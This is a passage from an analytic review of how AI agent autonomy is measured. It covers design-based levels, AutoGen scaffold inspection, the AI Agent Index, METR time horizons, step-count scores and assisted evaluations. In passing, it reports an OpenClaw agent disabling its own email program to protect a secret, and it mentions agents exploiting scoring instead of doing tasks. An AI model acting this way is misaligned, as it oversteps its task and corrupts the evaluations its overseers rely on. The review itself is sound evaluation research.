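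The remaining disagreement is partly about words. On Feng and colleagues' design-based definition, an agent with no means of contacting its user is at L5 even if it fails at everything. Morris and colleagues tie each level to the capability needed for people to deploy and adopt it successfully, so a failing agent has not unlocked the level. Feng and colleagues depart from their own definition in the test they propose, where an evaluator gives an agent more and more help until it succeeds, and an agent that succeeds without help counts as L5. This test measures $A_{\max}$, not $a$. A capable agent designed to ask permission at every step might succeed without help, and the test would then place it at L5, a level its developers did not choose.

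The design view best explains why one product can be at several levels at once. An OpenClaw user who switches to "allow always" lets the agent do more alone without making it more skilled. The same view explains why some developers hold a strong agent back so that users can learn or remain accountable. Shao and colleagues found a related pattern in what they call the automation "red light" zone, which consists of tasks that workers were reluctant to hand over even though experts thought AI could already do them.

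Permission is often not enough to make an agent act autonomously, and capability better explains why. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted access to a computer and ways to schedule their own work, and explicitly told at least one of them to act autonomously. The agents rarely used the scheduling and kept asking for instructions. Software faults may account for some of this, but the researchers saw no change after fixing the setup. Morris and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem, arguing that their three highest levels of autonomy may work well only if the AI has certain skills for managing its own work, such as learning when to ask for help.

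## Grading autonomy from code and documentation

If developers design an agent's autonomy, an evaluator should be able to assess some of it by reading the software, without running the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for language-model agents. They inspected each application's scaffold and gave it one of three grades on each of five attributes.

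| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Any action, by running code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host machine | The internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on the number of turns | No limit |
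| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The first two attributes describe the agent's possible impact, and the other three describe oversight. Cihon and colleagues count both impact and oversight as autonomy because they want to inform rules about risk. If autonomy means only working without user involvement, the human-in-the-loop attribute is the only one that measures it directly, while actions and environment are closer to efficacy.

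### From a setting to a grade

Every AutoGen agent has a setting called `human_input_mode`, which determines the application's grade. With `ALWAYS`, the agent asks for human input after each step, and the application gets the lower grade. With `TERMINATE`, the agent consults the user only about when to stop, and the application gets the middle grade. With `NEVER`, the agent runs without waiting for anyone once started, and the application gets the higher grade. An application whose agents have different values gets the middle grade.

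A rater can find this setting with a text search, but its value can be misleading. An agent set to `ALWAYS` may still go ahead after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. It then works like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a person has a limited time to object. The user may still influence several agents set to `NEVER` if another agent talks to the user throughout and directs them. That influence depends on how the directing agent passes instructions on.

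### Ten applications

The pilot covered ten applications. Five were the most popular projects that depended on AutoGen, and Cihon and colleagues picked the other five for their significance. Three researchers graded each application and then reached a consensus. Eight applications got the higher grade for actions, seven for environment, seven for human in the loop and three for orchestration. None got it for observability, because all ten kept logs or showed users what was happening.

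Dream Team, a group of agents for development and quality assurance, received every grade at least once. The grades below come from the pilot, and the last column follows from its scoring rules.

| Attribute | What the rater looks for | Grade | What the grade implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Whether `code_execution_config` switches off code execution | Higher | The agents can write and run any code |
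| Environment | `use_docker` and `browser_config` | Middle | The code runs in a container, with access to a browser |
| Orchestration | A maximum number of rounds or automatic replies | Middle | The agents' conversation has to end |
| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` | Higher | The agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Logs and displays | Lower | The user can see what the agents are doing |

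The fourth grade is doubtful. Cihon and colleagues also write that one of Dream Team's agents requires a person, while the agents that carry out the work do not. Under their own rules, such a mixture belongs in the middle. They describe GraphRAG, an application for reasoning over data, in the same words but give it the lower grade. The grade for one attribute can evidently depend on an unstated judgement about which of an application's agents matters most.

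Another application, GPT-Academic, can run any code on the host machine, with no limit on the number of turns, but is supposed to ask a person at every step. It got the higher grade for actions, environment and orchestration, and the lower one for human in the loop.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that AutoGen's default settings matter, because most developers kept them. AutoGen runs code in a protective container by default, and the exception they name is Composio, which consistently ran code outside it. But in the pilot they graded seven of the ten applications as having an unconstrained environment, which is hard to reconcile with most developers keeping the default. These ten are therefore weak evidence that safe defaults spread to applications, though the idea is reasonable.

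### Why the raters disagreed

Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which expresses how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and $P_e$ is the share that would match by chance. Overall, kappa was 0.64, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human in the loop and 0.60 for environment, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

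Actions were hard to rate because AutoGen's settings do not control everything an application can do. A developer can write custom tools or add a second framework, and a rater has to find those and work out what they allow. To rate observability, the raters had to decide whether the logs only help developers debug or also let users follow the agent's work. That depends on who the users are, which the code does not show.

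The kappa for actions also makes agreement look worse than it was. If the individual ratings were spread like the consensus, with 80% in one grade and 20% in another, raters would match on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ of pairs by chance alone. A kappa of 0.30 then means that about 78% of pairs matched. For observability, where the consensus was split evenly between two grades, a kappa of 0.47 means that about 74% matched. The raters may therefore have agreed slightly more often about actions. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for grading how well an agent is engineered, shows the same effect. On one item, 74 of 80 ratings were identical, yet a coefficient similar to kappa was only 0.50.

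The human-in-the-loop grade can miss large differences in how much work agents do alone, even when all three raters agree perfectly. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. Both agents ask for approval, so raters could give them the same grade.

Even so, Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Measuring Data Science Automation*, found the human-in-the-loop grades useful for classifying tests of AI in data science. They added a grade below the lowest for assistants that do one specific task a person assigns. Most of the tests they surveyed covered either these assistants or fully autonomous agents, with little in between.

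### What inspection costs and what it misses

Reading an agent's code costs less than running the agent and cannot cause an accident. An evaluator can use the code to check whether an agent might delete files, without giving it any files to delete. Developers can also inspect an agent before it is finished, when changing a setting is still easy. Inspection is therefore a good first step, particularly if the result determines how securely to isolate the agent for later tests.

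But the scaffold is only part of the agent. If a developer replaces a weak model with a strong one and changes nothing else, all five grades stay the same, although the new agent may complete much more of a task without help. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that inspection misses both behaviour that emerges only in complex environments and the way an agent's actions change its later circumstances. Someone reading OpenClaw's code could have established that its agents were able to run any command, but could not have predicted that one of them would disable its own email program to protect a secret.

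Code inspection also gives limited information about outside tools. A line that sends a request to an outside service does not show what that service lets the agent do, and users can often connect more tools after release. Of the 30 commercial agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools.

Code also cannot show whether human approval is meaningful. The `ALWAYS` setting guarantees that the user is asked, but not that they read the request. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), overtrust, approval fatigue and declining skills weaken human checks, and people who build software entirely by conversation may be unable to review the code they are approving. For such a user, a lower autonomy grade based on required approval would overstate the amount of oversight.

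### Language models as inspectors

Cihon and colleagues proposed using AI to extend their method to all open-source AutoGen applications. Large collections of code are available, such as the 157 open-source agent projects assembled for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026). Naik and colleagues, who work mainly at the company Algen.AI, have since used AI to inspect 30 projects. They graded engineering maturity instead of autonomy, but several of their 40 criteria overlap with the AutoGen attributes, such as whether a run has a limit and whether consequential actions wait for approval.

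For each project, three language models graded the agent's autonomy from a selection of code and documentation, without running the agent. The median selection contained 11 files, while the median project had more than 130. The method produced a definite level for 18 projects but not for the other 12, because their selections left out files needed to decide. In one case, the list of files showed that the agent had tools for running commands, but the selection did not include the code that might restrict those tools.

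A second panel that saw the same files gave the same level to 27 of the 30 projects. When panels saw different versions of the evidence, they agreed on only 11 of 22, which was no better than chance. AI inspection appears repeatable once someone has chosen the files, but choosing them is a large part of the task. The judges all came from one family of models, so their agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. Software confirmed that 99% of the first panel's quotations were in the files, but nobody has checked whether those quotations supported the ratings.

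Naik and colleagues also treat missing settings differently from the AutoGen pilot, which gave an application the higher grade for orchestration if its code set no limit on turns. They count a limit that the framework applies by default, even if it does not appear in the application's code. Their approach is sounder because a rater can conclude little from a missing setting without knowing the framework's default. Conversely, the LangGraph framework provides a way to require approval but leaves it off by default, so finding the approval code does not prove that an agent uses it.

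### Grading commercial agents from public documents

Outsiders cannot inspect most commercial agents in this way. Of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' *2025 AI Agent Index*, 23 are fully closed, and the other seven publish only their framework or scaffold. The index therefore relies on documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. The researchers opened accounts where they could, but ran no experiments. They read the documentation instead of the code even for the open-source agents.

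The AI Agent Index records 45 facts about each product, including its level on Feng and colleagues' scale, which runs from L1, where the user operates the agent, to L5, where the user only observes it. The index's summary page gives these ranges.

| Type of product | Number | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 |
| Business platforms | 13 | L1 to L2 during design, L3 to L5 in use |

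Some products fall outside these ranges. The index classes Claude Code as a chat application but places it at L1 to L4, because one mode only allows it to plan and another allows it to take many steps without approval. ChatGPT Agent, also a chat application, reaches L4 too. A buyer who relied on the type alone would underestimate the autonomy of both.

Seven of the researchers did the grading. Each was responsible for certain facts about all 30 products, which should make the autonomy levels more consistent, and at least one colleague reviewed every entry. The reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries (under 3%), but most entries concern matters such as price or place of incorporation, so the figure is weak evidence of how often two people would independently choose the same autonomy level. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and only four of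 the 30 products received substantive comments.

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Information was missing much more often for safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that run autonomously do not. The researchers write "None" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent and "None found" when they could find no information, so a product without a documented stop button may still have one.

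The most autonomous agents are not necessarily the best documented. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 products operate at "frontier levels of autonomy", and only four of them disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to its underlying model. These figures are as of 31 December 2025, and companies can change an agent's permissions with an update.

### Combining the evidence

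Naik and colleagues rank evidence by how strongly someone has checked it, from documentation through code to independent tests. Their scheme awards zero to seven "stripes", and documentation and code alone can earn an agent at most two. To earn more, its developers must demonstrate safe behaviour in runs. When testing the approval step, they must reach every consequential tool at least once, including with hostile text meant to trigger it, and repeat each scenario at least five times. The scheme requires runs because an approval step may be present in the code but switched off by a setting in production.

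The same ranking does not work for every question about autonomy.

| Question | Documents | Code | Observed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agent ask before acting? | The developer's stated policy | The approval step and its settings, if the files are complete | Whether it asked in the cases observed |
| What can it change? | Advertised tools | Tools and access in the inspected version | What it did change, but not everything it could |
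| How well does it work alone? | Only results that the developer reports | Almost nothing | Its success on the tasks tested |
| Does approval catch mistakes? | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Yes, if real users take part |

Running an agent is the only way to get direct evidence of its performance, but its code is better evidence of permissions it rarely uses. Code is also better evidence of a firm limit on the agent, provided the rater has seen everything that could override that limit.

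The index's entry for Claude Code lists permission requirements for editing files and running commands, which an evaluator with access to the code and a user's settings could confirm. The entry also states that the agent asks for clarification "as needed". Whether it recognises when clarification is needed depends on the model and the task, so an evaluator would have to test it with unclear requests.

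## Grading autonomy by the hardest task an agent completes alone

An evaluator has to run an agent to find out how well it works alone. One approach is to give it increasingly difficult tasks without help and grade it by the hardest ones it completes. This requires a scale of difficulty that can rank very different tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and derives its time-horizon metric from that. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) counts a task's steps instead.

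### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

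The first step is to time professionals with about five years of relevant experience, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If two people take 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{30 \times 120} = 60$ minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable attempts.

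The agent then attempts each task about eight times. Software scores each run as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, a run succeeds if it reaches a threshold that represents human performance. According to METR, its staff use a small separate set of tasks before these runs to choose a scaffold that suits the model. Afterward, they look for cases where the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.

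The researchers then fit a curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the task's length in human time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the agent's results. When $t = h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

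Suppose an agent succeeds at 50% of tasks that take a person 60 minutes and 80% of those that take 15. Its horizon is 60 minutes. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

At 15 minutes, the odds are 4 to 1 and $h/t$ is also 4, so $\beta = 1$. Each doubling of the task's length therefore halves the odds, and the curve predicts 20% success at four hours.

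| Human time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The same agent has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 99% horizon, estimated from the curve, of about 36 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

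A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks the agent always completes with tasks it always fails. In METR's example, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. For 83% of agent-task pairs, every run had the same outcome, whereas METR's type of model would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Running a failed task again may therefore not help much.

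METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is closer to what METR means, since each fix can reveal problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### From two seconds to 12 hours

In the 2025 results, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled every 207 days on average (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days), which means it grew about 3.4-fold a year. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

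Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs. A version of GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder. Kwa and colleagues gave better recovery from mistakes as one of the main reasons for the longer horizons.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

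Within weeks, the task set was again too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally. To locate the point where an agent fails half the time, evaluators need enough tasks that are too hard for it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

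METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and tasks that were more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

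METR's update says in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that a single attempt at a 30-hour task takes a professional nearly four working days, and METR needs several successful attempts for a good estimate. Another is that software cannot easily score work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not apply to all work that takes a person 12 hours.

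### How well human time predicts success

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, $f$, that the data could bend:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

The number $\alpha$ is the model's ability. If METR's assumption were exactly right, $f$ would be a straight line. It was nearly straight for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, since the newest have horizons far above half an hour. But the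 line may not stay straight for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They found that their estimates of ability, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's numbers may rank models well even where they are a poor guide to which tasks a model can do.

The time a task takes people is a weaker guide to its difficulty for agents outside software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that agents used more steps on tasks that take people longer, but their success did not fully follow human time. Many tasks that people found easy were hard for agents because of what the agents had to perceive and click on. Even within software, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those where the environment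 changed or resources were limited. But success on messier tasks improved at a similar rate to success on less messy ones.

The gap may be larger in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated the extrapolated horizons by converting models' scores on a different index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The gap is still too large to ignore when using a horizon to decide which work to delegate.

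### Why longer tasks are harder

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism that would connect time horizons to the number of steps. Suppose a task has $n$ independent steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and a single error ruins the task. Its success rate is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\varepsilon}.$$

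An agent that makes errors in 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. A small improvement in reliability, from 99% to 99.5% per step, doubles the length of task it can complete with the same odds, to 138 steps.

The mechanism is too simple to explain METR's results fully. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but it would be only about 3.1 times shorter if every step took a person equally long. Agents also mostly succeed on every run of a task or fail on every run, whereas independent errors would make the results vary. Some steps must be much harder than others for a particular agent. Agents can correct their errors too, which the formula does not account for.

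### Counting a task's steps

Wang and colleagues define autonomy as the most complex class of tasks that an agent can complete from start to finish with acceptable reliability. To measure complexity, they start from the trajectories of agents on existing tests. An automated procedure groups low-level actions, such as clicks, into steps with a goal, and groups those into larger steps. For example, when an agent edits slides, adjusting the title fonts and switching between colour themes are both part of the larger step of editing the layout and theme. Each larger step counts as a task, and its complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains, so editing the layout and theme has a complexity of 2 if those are its only two parts.

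For each level of complexity $k$, let $V^k$ be the set of tasks at that level. The success rate and the agent's autonomy level are

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{|V^k|}\sum_{v \in V^k}\text{status}(v), \qquad \text{Autonomy} = \max\{k \mid SR(k) \ge H\},$$

where $\text{status}(v)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $H$ is the success threshold, such as 80%. A higher number means more autonomy, but the levels have no connection with the five or six named levels on other scales.

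Wang and colleagues sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 tests to compare with the work people do in the United States. The tests are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for only 7.6% of American employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the test examples, although 88% of its work is digital.

To check the complexity measure, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions of tasks at adjacent levels. The model rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the sample was small. They describe it as "10 pairs across all complexity levels", though ten comparisons could only produce a multiple of 10%, so there must have been more. Even with 50 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 72% to 93%. They also conclude that tasks at the same level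 are comparably complex, which does not follow, because five-step tasks could differ greatly in complexity even if every one of them were more complex than every four-step task.

Software engineering was one of the agents' best fields, but their success there fell sharply as tasks became more complex. They showed greater autonomy in design. In fields other than computing, business and office work, most tasks had a complexity of no more than 6, so a low level in those fields may reflect a lack of difficult tests rather than a lack of ability.

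Agents did best at self-contained activities, such as analysing or producing work. They struggled to find information and to coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. On the few coding tests that allowed a fair comparison, the OpenHands scaffold did better than SWE-agent, and Claude models did better than GPT models, chiefly at medium complexity.

### A level that skips a failure

The formula takes the highest level that passes, even if a lower one fails. Suppose an agent has these success rates and the threshold is 0.8:

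| Complexity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Passes at 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Levels 1, 2 and 4 pass, so the agent's autonomy level is 4. A user who relied on that grade would give it three-step tasks and see 30% of them fail. Such dips are plausible, since Wang and colleagues themselves found agents struggling with certain kinds of simple task. A safer rule would require every level up to $k$ to pass:

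$$\max\{k \mid SR(j) \ge H \text{ for all } j \le k\}.$$

This gives the agent level 2. METR's method cannot produce the same contradiction, because its curve always falls as tasks get longer, but the curve would also hide a real dip in the success rate.

The dip could also be due to chance. If the 0.82 at level 4 came from 50 independent tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.71 and 0.93. Wang and colleagues write that an agent should exceed the threshold "with statistical confidence", but their formula compares only the observed rate with the threshold. An evaluator could fix this by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach $H$.

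The success rates are also meant to help users divide up work. If a task is too complex for the agent to reach the threshold, Wang and colleagues recommend splitting it into simpler ones. In the example above, that could lower the success rate. The agent completes a four-step task 82% of the time, but if someone splits it into a three-step task and a one-step task with independent results, both succeed only $0.70 \times 0.95 \approx 67\%$ of the time. Two two-step tasks give $0.90^2 = 81\%$, which is no real improvement. Splitting helps mainly when someone checks each part and has the agent redo what went wrong, but then the agent is no longer working alone.

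### Human time or steps

Wang and colleagues object to human time as a measure of a task's difficulty because it also depends on the abilities of the people who do the task. Results from Kwa and colleagues support this objection. When they had people fix issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', which makes sense because an agent also starts without knowing the software. METR therefore recommends taking a two-hour task to mean one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

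*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much such differences affect the results. An error as large as the typical difference between the people METR timed would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If everyone METR timed had taken twice as long, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error depended on the length of the task, for instance if METR had given the harder tasks to better people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

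Step counts avoid differences between people, but they vary between agents because the steps come from an agent's trajectory. A detour can make the same task look more complex, and giving up early can make a hard task look simple. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by merging repetitive actions, so a hundred similar clicks need not count as a hundred steps, but different approaches to the same task can still have different numbers of steps. The procedure that identifies the steps also determines whether each one succeeded, so a mistake in reading a trajectory can affect both the difficulty and the score.

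A step count also treats all steps as equal, even though copying ten figures into a spreadsheet may take ten steps and finding the flaw in a proof may take one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mostly leaves out how steps depend on each other and how the environment changes, because these are hard to estimate from task descriptions. The time a person takes to do the task reflects all of these factors to some extent, since people slow down when a step is hard or the situation changes.

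*BRIDGE* (2026) infers each task's difficulty from how well many models do on it, then uses tasks with known human completion times to convert difficulty into human time. This can estimate how long a task would take a person even if nobody has timed it, but the conversion still depends on whom the researchers timed.

Neither scale has units of equal size. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability does, so nobody can compare the sizes of two improvements as they could two changes in temperature. An agent at level 4 is not twice as capable as one at level 2, nor is an agent with a four-hour horizon twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon.

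The time people take to complete a task is still a better measure than step count for comparing agents, because evaluators can measure it without using the agents they want to grade and can describe the people they timed. Step count is more useful for diagnosing where in a task an agent tends to fail.

### Capability without help

Both scores measure what an agent can do without help, and they depend on the scaffold as well as the model. On METR's original tasks, for example, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with one set of evaluation software and 78 minutes with another, where its success rate was also significantly lower.

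Neither score measures what an agent is allowed to do or what it usually does. Wang and colleagues call their measure "autonomy", but "capability without help" would be more accurate.

The scores also don't measure how much help an agent would have needed. One agent may fail a four-hour task because it lacks a fact that its user could have supplied in a sentence, while another may fail because it misunderstood the whole problem. Both get a zero, although the first would be far more useful to someone willing to answer a question.

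## Tests that vary how much a human helps

An evaluator can find out how much help an agent needs by repeating a task with someone available to assist. The answer matters for safety. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that fails unless its user approves a step. Under a safety policy based only on unaided success, the first would count as more dangerous, although the risks are similar if the second needs only one click.

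To isolate the effect of help, the evaluator has to keep the task, model and scaffold the same in every run.

### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose assisted evaluation. The evaluator chooses a success threshold, $T$, and a standby user, who can be a person or another AI agent. The agent being tested then attempts the tasks in rounds.

1. The agent works alone. If its success rate reaches $T$, it is at L5.
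2. If not, the user approves or rejects its actions in the next round. Reaching $T$ now puts it at L4.
3. If it still falls short, the user also answers questions and gives feedback, as a consultant would (L3).
4. Next, the user does part of the work as a collaborator (L2).
5. Finally, the user directs the work and the agent assists (L1).

The user logs every intervention, and the evaluator bases the grade on what the user actually did in the round that reached $T$. If $S_\ell$ is the success rate with the help typical of level $\ell$, the procedure amounts to

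$$\text{level} = \max\{\ell \mid S_\ell \ge T\}.$$

An L1 grade takes five rounds. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects the agent to reach, then reducing the help after a success and increasing it after a failure. They present the whole method as a sketch and report no trial of it.

Suppose an agent has these results:

| Help | Success rate | Reaches 0.8 | Reaches 0.9 |
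|---|---|---|---|
| None (L5) | 0.55 | No | No |
| Approvals (L4) | 0.70 | No | No |
| Consultation (L3) | 0.84 | Yes | No |

With $T = 0.8$, the agent is at L3. With $T = 0.9$, the evaluator must move on to collaboration, and the agent gets L2 at best. With $T = 0.5$, the agent would have been at L5 after the first round. A level from this procedure therefore can't be interpreted without its threshold. The level is also uncertain because the success rate is an estimate. If the 0.84 came from 100 independent tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.76 to 0.90.

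A better helper can also change the grade. An approver who spots wrong actions and explains each rejection might raise the second round from 0.70 to 0.81, which would put the same agent at L4. The helper matters even more in the later rounds, where a skilled collaborator can do all the difficult parts, and success at L1 may be mostly due to the user.

The shorter version of the procedure works only if more help never lowers the success rate, but in practice it sometimes does. Suppose an agent succeeds on 82% of tasks alone, 78% with approvals and 85% with consultation. An evaluator who starts with no help grades it L5. One who starts with consultation sees the agent pass, then sees it fail with approvals, and stops at L3.

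The levels also rank the kind of help an agent needs, not the amount, so an agent that needs fifty approvals can be at L4 while one that needs a single question answered is at L3. The log is a better way to judge which agent would take up less of a person's time.

Feng and colleagues meant to measure autonomy separately from capability, but an agent designed to ask permission at every step still gets L5 if it succeeds alone. Its grade depends on how the evaluator handles unanswered requests in the first round. If the scaffold waits for an approval that never comes, the agent fails and gets L4 or below. If the test software approves everything automatically, the agent may finish and get L5. A developer can also raise the grade by installing a stronger model, without changing when the agent is supposed to ask. The procedure measures how little help an agent needs to succeed, which is useful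 to know but is a form of capability.

### Requested, needed and imposed help

Feng and colleagues write that an evaluation should measure the human involvement an agent requests, but then describe a procedure for finding the minimum it needs. An evaluator has to measure requested and needed involvement differently, and humans also give some help that an agent neither requests nor needs.

| Help | What the evaluator does | What the result describes |
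|---|---|---|
| Requested | Makes help available, never volunteers it, and counts the requests | When the agent chooses to ask |
| Needed | Withholds help, then adds it until the agent succeeds | What the agent can do with little help |
| Imposed | Intervenes at set points, whether or not the agent asks | How the agent performs under a certain kind of supervision |

An evaluator who reports only the number of interruptions does not distinguish between three cases. An agent may ask for help it does not need, such as when it asks its user to confirm a font. It may also fail to ask for help it does need and, for example, invent a customer's address. Finally, a compulsory approval step may force it to stop even when its action is correct.

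### HAS-Bench

HAS-Bench, which Wu and colleagues released in July 2026, divides human involvement into clarification (supplying missing information), feedback (judging a plan or draft) and control (approving, blocking or taking over an action). The agent requests each of these through a special tool, which pauses the agent until the user's reply is added to its memory. An evaluator can run a task at different levels of the Human Agency Scale, from A1 to A5, by changing the settings for these tools and for the user's behaviour.

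| Setting | Help the agent can request | What the user does | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, full automation | None, and its prompt mentions no user it could ask | Nothing | Yes |
| A2, minimal input | Limited clarification or approval | Confirms a few key steps | No |
| A3, equal partnership | All three kinds | Responds to requests | Yes |
| A4, agent-assisted | All three kinds | Also volunteers information | Yes |
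| A5, human-driven | Continuous feedback and control | Directs the work throughout | No |

In one task, a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. At A1, the agent changes the booking without asking and wrongly keeps the business-class cabin. At A3, it asks about the cabin, shows the customer the flights it has found and gets permission before changing the booking. The agent also succeeds at A4, but it asks more questions and seeks approval more often, and the conversation takes 50% more turns than at A3.

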